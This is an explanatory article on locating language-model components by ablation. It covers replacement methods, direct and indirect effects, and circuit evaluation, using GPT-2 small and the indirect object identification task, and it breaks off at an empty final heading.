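# Locating model components by ablation and remeasurement, and why the located sets come out too small

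## What does it mean to ablate a component and measure again?

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network and observing how the network's output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained models compute their outputs, use it to find which parts of a language model serve a given behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a sentence. They disable a part while the model processes a text, compare the output with that of the intact model, and take a large change as evidence that the part matters. The ablation lasts only for that run and doesn't change the trained weights.

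The parts of a language model depend on one another, so disabling one can change what the others contribute. A part that seemed idle may matter once another is gone. Some researchers therefore score all the parts again in the damaged model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this arrangement in a way that much later work has taken over: every layer computes something from the current vector at a token position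 and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one step of it as an equation, which in words is

stream after layer *l* = stream after layer *l* − 1 + attention output of layer *l* + MLP output of layer *l*

After the last layer, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

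The attention part of a layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between token positions. It gives a weight to each token up to the current position, mixes information from those tokens according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Programmers usually write a layer's heads as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that the result equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. A researcher can therefore switch off one head and leave the others in the same layer untouched.

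The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number. A "component" is any part that adds its own output to the stream, whether a head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron.

After the last layer the model normalises the stream (it rescales the vector to a standard size) and multiplies it by a final matrix. This produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Under softmax, the difference between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

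probability of A ÷ probability of B = e^(logit of A − logit of B)

Much of the work on ablation uses GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in all. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, so testing every head takes little compute. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested all 144 heads on 48 prompts in 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor.

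### The running example and its measure

In the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it as a test case and generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause solves the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists some practical reasons the task has stayed popular, including that the right answer is a single token and that the templates vary in controlled ways.

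The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, since words like "the" can also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, presumably because a third word can be more probable than both names.

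Accuracy can miss the damage an ablation does, because it changes only when an answer flips. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that solves IOI 99.9% of the time, and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's lead over the wrong one. That lead was 5.26 for this model, and an ablation could halve it and leave every answer correct. The logit difference would register that damage, and also damage to a model that already fails every item, whose accuracy can't fall further. In *ObserverBench* (2026), which uses the same kind of prompt, an effect of 1 means that the removal cut the right name's lead by one logit, which divides the odds in favor of that name by about 2.7.

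The measure also misses any head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps because the head detects that some name should come next. Ablating such a head doesn't change the difference between the two scores, however useful the head is. The choice of measure therefore determines which components a search can find.

### The single-component sweep

The basic procedure goes through the model one component at a time:

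1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the average logit difference.
2. Choose one head and replace its output with something uninformative (zero, an average, or its value on another input). Let the model compute everything after it as usual.
3. Record the new average and subtract it from the intact one.
4. Restore the head and go on to the next.
5. When every head has had its turn, rank them by the size of the change.

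In symbols, with LD for the average logit difference:

effect of head *h* = LD(intact) − LD(*h* ablated)

A positive effect means that the head was contributing to the right answer. Some heads have a negative effect, which means that the model's output favors the right name more strongly without them.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), Huang ran this sweep on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a copying task instead of IOI and the log-probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang's code checked that removing the intervention restored the original output exactly, since any leftover effect would contaminate the next head's score. Huang ran the sweep separately on two halves of the data, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.974, so the order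 of the heads was not due to the particular prompts used.

A stable ranking doesn't show that the top-ranked heads are important, because every ranking has a top. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) makes this point about its ranking of 1,600 heads, and compares the top-ranked heads with random sets of the same size before drawing conclusions from them.

One sweep sometimes seems to be enough. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ran IOI on two families of open models, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In the Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, ablating the top head made the model prefer the wrong name. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same ablation removed 89.6% of the logit difference. Ablating a random head from the middle layers did not reduce the logit difference and in several cases increased it. In the Pythia models, it took two to five ablations to remove 80% of the logit difference.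 The Qwen models evidently have a bottleneck for this task, and a sweep finds a bottleneck easily. When several heads share the task, the ranking is harder to interpret.

### What "measuring again" can mean

Researchers take several different measurements after a removal, and the word "remeasure" could fit any of them.

The simplest way to measure again is to look at the model's output with the component disabled, which is step 3 of the sweep. This shows how much performance the model lost overall, but not what the other components did while that one was disabled.

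Another is to measure what the remaining components contribute in the damaged model. McGrath and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They first calculated how much each layer's output added to the logit of the model's top choice in the intact run. Then they ablated one layer and calculated all the contributions again. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. One damaged run gives a reading for every layer without ablating anything else. The reading measures how much a layer now adds to that logit, but not how much the model would lose if that layer were ablated too.

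To learn that, one has to repeat the whole sweep inside the damaged model. Some set of components *S* stays disabled throughout, and the researcher disables each remaining head on top of it:

effect of head *h* with *S* removed = LD(*S* ablated) − LD(*S* and *h* ablated)

This is remeasurement in the strict sense. It gives every remaining component a second score, which requires another run for each one. Comparing the two scores distinguishes heads that were important all along, which have a large effect in both rounds, from heads that became important because of the removal, whose effect jumps from nearly nothing. Gong and colleagues build their method on this comparison, although they measure changes in the model's whole output distribution and not only in two logits. They call *S*, the set of components the researcher has already identified, the primary set.

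### Where the method comes from and what people want from it

Ablation is modelled on lesion studies in neuroscience. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains, researchers damage a region of the brain, and if some behaviour suffers, they assume that the region helps produce it. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell first applied the word "ablation" to technical systems. The same paper notes that in most deep learning "ablation studies" today, researchers leave out a new module to show that it improves performance, and learn little about how the finished network works.

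Researchers have also long removed units from networks to understand or shrink them. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) credits Sietsma and Dow with checking for redundant units in 1988, and notes that testing pairs and larger groups soon takes too much computation. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed units from a small image classifier and found that removing two together reduced performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

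Two works from 2019 set the pattern for transformers. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a switch set to 1 or 0 and turned heads off one at a time. In the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence) of an English-to-French translation model, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those the translations improved. Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those ranked lowest by an approximate importance score. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of the heads in BERT, Google's text-processing model, without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Most heads could therefore be removed individually, but only a minority could be removed together without noticeable harm.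 The paper describes a head whose removal does no harm as "redundant given the rest of the model", so the same head may be needed once others are gone.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed many more heads using a different method. They gave each encoder head of a translation model a learnable gate, then kept training the encoder with a penalty on open gates, so the remaining heads could adjust as others closed. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality on a 100-point scale, by 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation, were removed last.

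By 2022 the technique had become routine. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models and reported more than 50,000 head ablations, though none in the largest models.

People want the located set for different purposes, and a set that is too small does different harm in each case. Someone who prunes a model to make it faster only needs to know which components can be removed, and can check the result directly. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour needs to know every component involved. Wang and colleagues named 26 heads for IOI and tested whether the list was complete. Editing and steering are the most demanding uses, because anyone who wants to switch a behaviour off has to reach every component that can produce it, including components that do little as long as the others work. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*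 (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work in which researchers suppressed selected heads to reduce toxic output.

### What the ranking takes for granted

A sweep scores each head with all the other heads present. Treating the top-ranked heads as the set that serves the behaviour assumes that the rest of the model stays as it was, so that a head's score would be the same whatever else was missing. Kadem and Zheng observe that this assumption frequently fails. If two heads do the same job and either one suffices, removing either alone changes almost nothing, so both rank at the bottom, and only removing both shows their effect.

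The assumption is less safe than the additive form of the residual stream can make it look. The final stream is a sum, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that changing one term alters the input of every later layer, and those layers then add something different. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes and found that later components often partly compensated for the missing head. On IOI prompts like the one about Mary and John, Gong and colleagues disabled the three heads that contribute most to writing the correct name into the output. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads that have little effect in the intact model replaced most of the lost contribution.

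## How must an ablation be done for the change to mean something?

In the second step of a sweep, the researcher replaces a head's output with something uninformative and runs the rest of the model. The size of the effect depends on what replaces the output, where in the computation the replacement happens, and how the researcher measures the result. A poor choice can give a large score to a head that does nothing specific to the task, or a score near zero to a head that matters.

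### What goes in the component's place

Write *a*(*x*) for a component's output on prompt *x*. The common ablations differ only in the value that replaces it:

| Ablation | *a*(*x*) becomes | What it removes | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component adds | Later layers lose even the part that never varies |
| Mean | The average of *a*(*x*′) over a set of prompts *x*′ | Whatever varies between those prompts | The average may match no real output |
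| Resample | *a*(*x*′) for one random prompt *x*′ | Information about *x* | Information about *x*′ enters and may conflict with the rest |
| Counterfactual | *a*(*x*\*), where *x*\* is a chosen partner of *x* | Only what differs between *x* and *x*\* | Little, if the partner is close |
| Optimal | The constant *a*\* that changes the model's output least | Whatever varies between prompts | As little as any constant can |

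Zero ablation is the simplest method and needs no other prompts. But a head may add much the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, plus a part that depends on the names. Zeroing the head removes both, even though the later layers were trained with the constant part present. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across prompts, so the choice of method partly determines which task the researcher is studying. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Mean ablation suits a researcher who takes that mechanism for granted and studies how the model picks the right name.

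They also show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so we know what each connection carries. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing it destroys information the program needs, but resampling replaces the positions with identical ones and changes nothing. A search by zero ablation therefore correctly includes this connection, and a search by resampling correctly leaves it out.

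The replacement value can also lower performance by itself. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the model needed, from what they call spoofing, where the new value inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or present it with a contradiction that never came up in training. Suppose a head writes "Mary" into the stream, and the researcher swaps in its output from a prompt about Tom. The swap deletes "Mary", but it also adds "Tom" to a computation about Mary and John. Only the effect of the deletion is relevant to measuring what the head contributes.

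Optimal ablation is their attempt to isolate it:

*a*\* = the constant *a* that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the intact model's output

They find *a*\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. This holds even for a random replacement, because its expected damage is an average over the values it might take, and an average is never lower than its smallest term. Since *a*\* carries no information about the prompt either, any extra damage from zeroing, averaging or resampling must come from spoofing.

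The extra damage was large. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 33.0% of its effect under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zeroing. By this measure, the zero value itself causes most of the effect that zero ablation shows for a typical component. The ranking of components also changes with the method. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods where a good partner prompt exists, and they compared the other methods' rankings with its ranking. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zeroing.

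Optimal ablation is hard to use when measuring again after a removal, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. The researcher would have to refit the constants after each removal, and Li and Janson call doing this for every candidate set intractable. Optimal ablation is also, by construction, the choice that harms performance least, so its effects are best read as lower bounds.

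### Activations that no prompt could produce

Training shapes a model's later layers only for the activations that occur in training, and an ablation can easily produce others. Olsson and colleagues note that removing a head may shift the usual input of some MLP neurons so far that the neurons stop working properly, even if the head played no meaningful part in the behaviour. A sweep would still give that head a high score.

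Resampling replaces a component's value with one it really takes on another prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate components, note that several earlier studies prefer it for this reason. But natural values can still form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose that a model's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius *r*. Taking the first number from the activation (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, *r*√2 from its centre. This can happen with any shape except a box lined up with the axes. Resampling one head may similarly create an unnatural combination, since the heads beside it still respond to the current prompt.

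A shift outside the natural range is sometimes harmless. Grant and colleagues show that it has no effect on the output if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. They call a shift pernicious when it activates pathways that the model doesn't use on real prompts. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason.

In an unmodified model, nobody knows which results come about for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and activated only when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. On a pronoun task ("The king from Paris said that", followed by "he" or "she"), two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying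 the successes that depended on a planted pathway, because the activations in those cases tended to be closer to natural ones than the activations from genuine successes were.

This is a problem for simple warning systems. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that grade answers during training, flags a patched activation when it lies more than two units from the average, measured against the natural spread, and labels it pernicious if the effect is also at least a tenth of the original difference. Liu and Chen found this kind of distance inconsistent across models and tasks. A large effect doesn't show that an activation is pernicious either, because patching a component that matters also has a large effect.

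Their own test forces every later MLP neuron back into its natural range and checks how much of the result survives. It worked well when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on such activity. This is only partly reassuring, because the test missed nearly all planted pathways in which each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. The interventions were also patches and shifts of the residual stream, which resemble resampling more than zeroing, so we can't assume the same result for zero ablation of a head.

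### Removing one head and nothing else

A mistake in the code can matter more than any of this. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a row of 768 and multiplies the row by a matrix called the output projection, which gives the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the stream. With *z* for a head's 64 numbers and *W* for its own rows of the matrix,

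attention output = *z*₁*W*₁ + *z*₂*W*₂ + … + *z*₁₂*W*₁₂

Removing head 3 means setting *z*₃ to zero before the multiplication. An easy mistake is to zero the third block of 64 numbers in the layer's finished output instead. The code still runs without an error, because the row is 768 numbers long in both places. But every number in the finished output is a mixture of all 12 heads, so zeroing a block of it removes a little of each head without completely removing any of them.

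Huang found this error in an existing program and measured its effect. On the copying task, the correct and faulty scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, which is practically none, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. A reader could not spot the error from the faulty scores alone, since they also place some heads far above the rest.

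Even when a head is removed correctly, the experimenter must choose whether to let later heads change where they attend. In a full ablation, later heads compute their attention weights from the altered stream, so they may take information from different tokens than before. Olsson and colleagues also used a pattern-preserving ablation, which holds the attention weights at their values from the intact run and lets only the content that the heads move change. With the weights frozen, each head is a linear operation, so in a model without MLPs the ablation amounts to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through the removed head. This makes the score easy to interpret, but it leaves out any influence the head has on where later heads attend. In ordinary models, the ablation is not a simple subtraction because MLPs are not linear.

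A researcher can also disable only part of what a head does. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) studies heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The experiments, on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, compared removing these heads entirely with blocking only this attention pattern, and used randomly chosen heads as a control. If blocking the pattern lowers performance as much as removing the heads does, the heads probably contribute to the task through that pattern.

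### A measure that can move, and heads to compare with

Huang also tested GPT-2 small on simple addition, where it answered none of 200 questions correctly, compared with 99.5% on the copying task. Accuracy is a poor measure at either extreme, but the log-probability of the right answer could still rise or fall on both tasks. It averaged −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.06% and 44%.

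If a researcher picks the five highest-scoring heads out of 144 and reports those same scores, luck inflates them. Huang avoided this by choosing the top five heads on one half of the 200 copying examples and measuring them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which divides its probability by about 1.5.

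Whether 0.412 is a large effect depends on how much removing other heads matters. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and their average effect was 0.029. But four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, and removing any early head may do damage because so much depends on it. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from the same layers, excluding the selected ones, and their average effect was 0.051. No set of either kind reached 0.412, so neither chance nor depth in the network explains the result. These figures are average effects of removing one head at a time, and Huang didn't remove the five together.

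A head can pass all these checks and still have no special role in copying, because damaging it might hurt everything the model does. Huang therefore subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The selected heads had an average difference of 0.139, against 0.011 for random sets (*p* = 0.078). Huang then committed to doing a single larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reporting it whatever the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 and *p* rose to 0.274. The same test clearly succeeded in DistilGPT2, with a difference of 0.492 and *p* = 0.001.

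The five heads in GPT-2 small have a real, repeatable effect on the copying task, but the evidence doesn't support calling them copying heads. Addition is also an awkward comparison because the model can't add, so a fall in log-probability doesn't show damage to a working skill. A task the model does well would make a better control. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that part of the effect may come from zero being an unnatural value. The large gap between zero and optimal ablation in the same model makes that a serious possibility.

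### Damaging a good run and repairing a bad one

All the experiments so far start from a prompt the model handles normally and damage something. Researchers call this noising when the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. It tests necessity: does the behaviour suffer without this component's normal output? Denoising goes the other way. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, puts in one component's output from the clean prompt, and looks at how much of the original answer returns:

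restoration = (patched output − corrupted output) ÷ (clean output − corrupted output)

A value of 1 means full recovery. This tests sufficiency in a limited sense, which is whether the component's clean output is enough to restore the answer in that corrupted run.

Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour, denoising one of them restores it, but noising one of them has no effect. A component can also be necessary for the behaviour without restoring it when denoised, because it depends on another component whose output is still corrupted.

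In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) both removed and restored attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. The part they studied has 18 layers with three heads each, and they intervened before the output projection. One task was to predict *y* = *a* × *b* + *c*. When they removed heads, head 2 in layer 0 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either other head in any layer. When they restored heads, head 2 had its largest effect, 0.228 standard deviations, in layer 6, and the other two had effects about as large in layers 12 and 13. Someone who only restored heads would conclude that the three were equally important and that the computation happened in the middle layers, while someone who only removed them would pick out a single head in the first layer.

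On a second task, which squares the sum of 50 numbers, removing head 2 had the greatest effect in layer 16. Restoring clean outputs sometimes moved the prediction further from the clean answer, by up to 25.5% of the gap, presumably because the clean value didn't fit the values around it. The study covers only two artificial tasks. It also treats "head 2" as a single unit across layers, though a shared number doesn't show that heads in different layers do related work. Neither limitation affects the point about method, which is that restoration may not help most in the place where removal does the most harm.

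### One circuit, several scores

These choices also matter when researchers test a whole circuit. A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a task. They usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues, who found the 26-head IOI circuit, reported that 87% of the logit difference remained.

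Miller and colleagues repeated that test with small variations. They list six choices researchers must make, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. For the IOI circuit, resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%. The score also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged those. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so large errors in both directions can still produce a respectable average.

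Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark that fixes these choices so that methods can be compared, though fixing them doesn't make them correct. Each prompt comes with set partner prompts, because the partner largely defines the task. For example, if the partner replaces one name with a random name, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one. The benchmark also has two scores, because researchers had been using one word for different goals. One measures how well a method finds components that help performance. The other measures how well it finds components that match the full model's behavior, including those that push against the right answer.

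In recent work, circuit scores still depend on the ablation method. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored IOI circuits on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model. The hand-made 26-head circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resampling. A circuit found by Edge Pruning, an automatic method, scored 1.486 with mean ablation and 1.002 with resampling. The hand-made circuit is therefore closer to the full model when mean ablation is used, but the automatic one is closer when resampling is used.

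They also tested whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers, despite its score of 0.956. The score uses the average logit difference over all prompts, and the model gets nearly all of them right, so errors hardly affect it. In a separate test, adding omitted heads at selected token positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts the model gets right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The circuit had been too small to explain the model's failures, which the standard score did not reveal.

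### A checklist for a single component

Someone who wants to claim that a head matters for a behaviour can defend the claim much better after doing the following:

1. Name the replacement value and the prompts it came from, and repeat the measurement with at least one other kind of replacement.
2. Check in code that the intervention changes only the chosen head's numbers before the output projection, and that removing it restores the original output exactly.
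3. Use a graded measure such as the logit difference or log-probability, and report how well the intact model does the task.
4. Choose heads on one set of prompts and report their effects on another.
5. Compare them with many random sets of heads, and with sets from the same layers.
6. Before calling a head specific to the task, ablate it on a different task that the model can do.
7. Say whether the experiment damaged a clean run or repaired a corrupted one, and don't infer either result from the other.
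8. Show the spread across prompts as well as the average.
9. State which other components were intact during the measurement, because the score may change when they are not.

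## How does an ablation's effect travel through later layers?

Ablating a component removes its output from the final residual stream and from the input to every later layer, whose components may then produce different outputs. A sweep's score combines the direct effect of the removal with the effect of those later changes, and the two can have opposite signs. Some researchers measure them separately. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one procedure that only rescales a component's contribution to the logits, and another, ablation, that also removes its effect on all later layers.

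### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues define these effects in the notation of causal inference. Let *u* be the prompt and *Y* the output of interest, such as the answer's logit. *Z* is a component, *z* is its normal value on that prompt, and *z*′ is the replacement. The expression do(*Z* = *z*′) means that the researcher forces *Z* to take the value *z*′, whatever the earlier layers would have produced, and lets the rest of the model run. *M* stands for all the other components and *m*(*u*) for their normal values. Then

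total effect = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′)) − *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*))

direct effect = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′, *M* = *m*(*u*))) − *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*))

indirect effect = *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*, *M* = *m̃*)) − *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*))

For the total effect, everything after the component may change. For the direct effect, the researcher holds all the other components at their normal values, so only the component's own term in the final sum changes. The indirect effect is the reverse. The component keeps its normal value, while the others take the values *m̃* that the ablation would have given them. (McGrath and colleagues write *m̃* as the values from the replacement prompt. Read literally, that would also include differences that have nothing to do with *Z*.)

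These formulas give a useful component a negative effect, the reverse of the sweep's sign convention. Under either convention, the direct and indirect effects on a logit add up to the total effect as long as the final normalisation stays fixed, because the final stream is a sum. They may not add up for a probability or a loss, which are not linear in the stream.

A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, because only attention moves information between positions. In the Mary-and-John prompt, a head that marks the second "John" as a repeat can influence the prediction after "to" only through a later head.

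The term "indirect effect" also has another meaning in this literature. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) studies the effect of changing the prompt, for example by replacing a word in "The nurse said that". It treats neurons and heads as mediators, which pass on part of that change to the output. The indirect effect is the part of the prompt change's effect that passes through the component, including whatever the component writes directly to the output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the term in this sense for the result of an ordinary noising experiment. McGrath and colleagues would call the same number the component's total effect. So the indirect effect of 0.294 logits that Vaidyanathan and colleagues give for head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) includes the effect of the answer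 that the head writes directly into the output, as well as any effect through later heads.

### Why the unembedding shows only the direct effect

Measuring a direct effect doesn't require an ablation. Researchers call the final matrix, which turns the stream into logits, the unembedding. Write *W* for this matrix, σ for the size of the final stream and *G* for a learned rescaling. Then

logits = (sum of all the terms in the final stream) × *G* × *W* ÷ σ

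Now replace one component's output *a* with *ã*, and keep σ and every other output as they were. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

direct change in the logits = (*ã* − *a*) × *G* × *W* ÷ σ

For zero ablation, *ã* is zero, so the direct effect is the component's own output multiplied by the unembedding. With resampling, the result is nearly the same if the replacement prompt has a different answer, because *ã* then adds little to the original answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues also subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

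This takes little compute, because one run supplies the outputs of all components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. Ablating the heads one at a time would have taken more than 5,000 runs per prompt.

The method can't show anything beyond the direct effect, because it takes each later component's output from the intact run and never recomputes it. If a later component produced its output only because an earlier one was present, the method still attributes that output entirely to the later one.

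Keeping σ fixed is an approximation, because removing a component changes the size of the stream and so rescales every other term. Lieberum and colleagues found that this change is small for most components, but they warn that the approximation may fail for the last few layers, which contribute most of the stream's size. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested the approximation by replacing neurons' outputs only on their direct path to the logits. The results differed from the unembedding results only in magnitude.

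The individual readings add up to the components' net contribution to the logit, but they largely cancel each other out. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compared positive and negative contributions in 18 models and found that the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution. A large positive reading is therefore weak evidence that the model would do much worse without the component.

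### A worked example

Suppose that three components determine the answer's logit. Component A adds 2.0. A later component B adds 1.0, but only if A's output is present. Component C, later still, subtracts 0.7 times whatever A added, which is 1.4. In the intact model the logit is

2.0 + 1.0 − 1.4 = 1.6

A has a direct effect of 2.0 through the unembedding. If a researcher ablates A and recomputes the later layers, B's 1.0 and C's −1.4 disappear too. The logit falls from 1.6 to 0, so A's total effect is 1.6. The indirect effect is 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4. If A's 2.0 stayed in the final sum while B and C were computed with A ablated, the logit would rise by 0.4.

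Now add an early component E. Its output points in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, but B is active only when it receives the outputs of both E and A. Ablating E reduces B's output to zero and leaves A and C unchanged, so the logit falls from 1.6 to 0.6.

| Ablated component | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
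| C | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| E | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Using only the direct effects would leave out E, though B doesn't work without it, and would overestimate how much the model loses without A. Using only the total effects would give B and E the same score, though only B writes to the output. The total effects also add up to 2.2, more than the whole logit, because several of these ablations remove the same contribution.

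### Early components that act through later ones

Real circuits contain components like E. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they call name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Four earlier heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, affect the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where a head attends. When Wang and colleagues corrupted only this effect on the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference dropped. The earlier heads therefore affect the output by steering the name movers away from the wrong name. A search for heads with a large direct effect found only a few, all in the final layers.

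Lieberum and colleagues found a similar head in Chinchilla while studying how the model picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. They selected the 32 heads and 13 MLPs with the largest direct effects, which together made up 80% of the positive direct effect, and then patched each one separately to measure its total effect. Head 18 of layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect suggested. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last token, where later heads use it to choose the letter. This head had just enough direct effect to be selected. A head that moved the same information but had no direct effect would have been left out before they measured its total effect.

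One reason the unembedding misses such heads is that a component in the middle of the model may write information in a form that later components can use but the unembedding can't decode. In a 12-layer model, Oskin measured how well one component's output matched what a later component responds to. The correlation was −0.02 when Oskin decoded the earlier component's output with the unembedding, and 0.28 when Oskin described both in the receiving layer's terms. The second correlation is still modest, but it beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases.

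*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the errors of a direct reading by their severity for early heads. The mildest comes from the final rescaling, which is roughly the same for every head at a given step and so doesn't change their ranking at that step. Later attention heads can cause larger errors by amplifying a head's contribution or cancelling it, and cancellation can even reverse the sign of the head's true effect. MLPs cause the worst errors, because a head's output may point towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it. No linear reading of the head's output can reveal this, because the MLP's transformation is nonlinear.

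### Later changes that offset the loss

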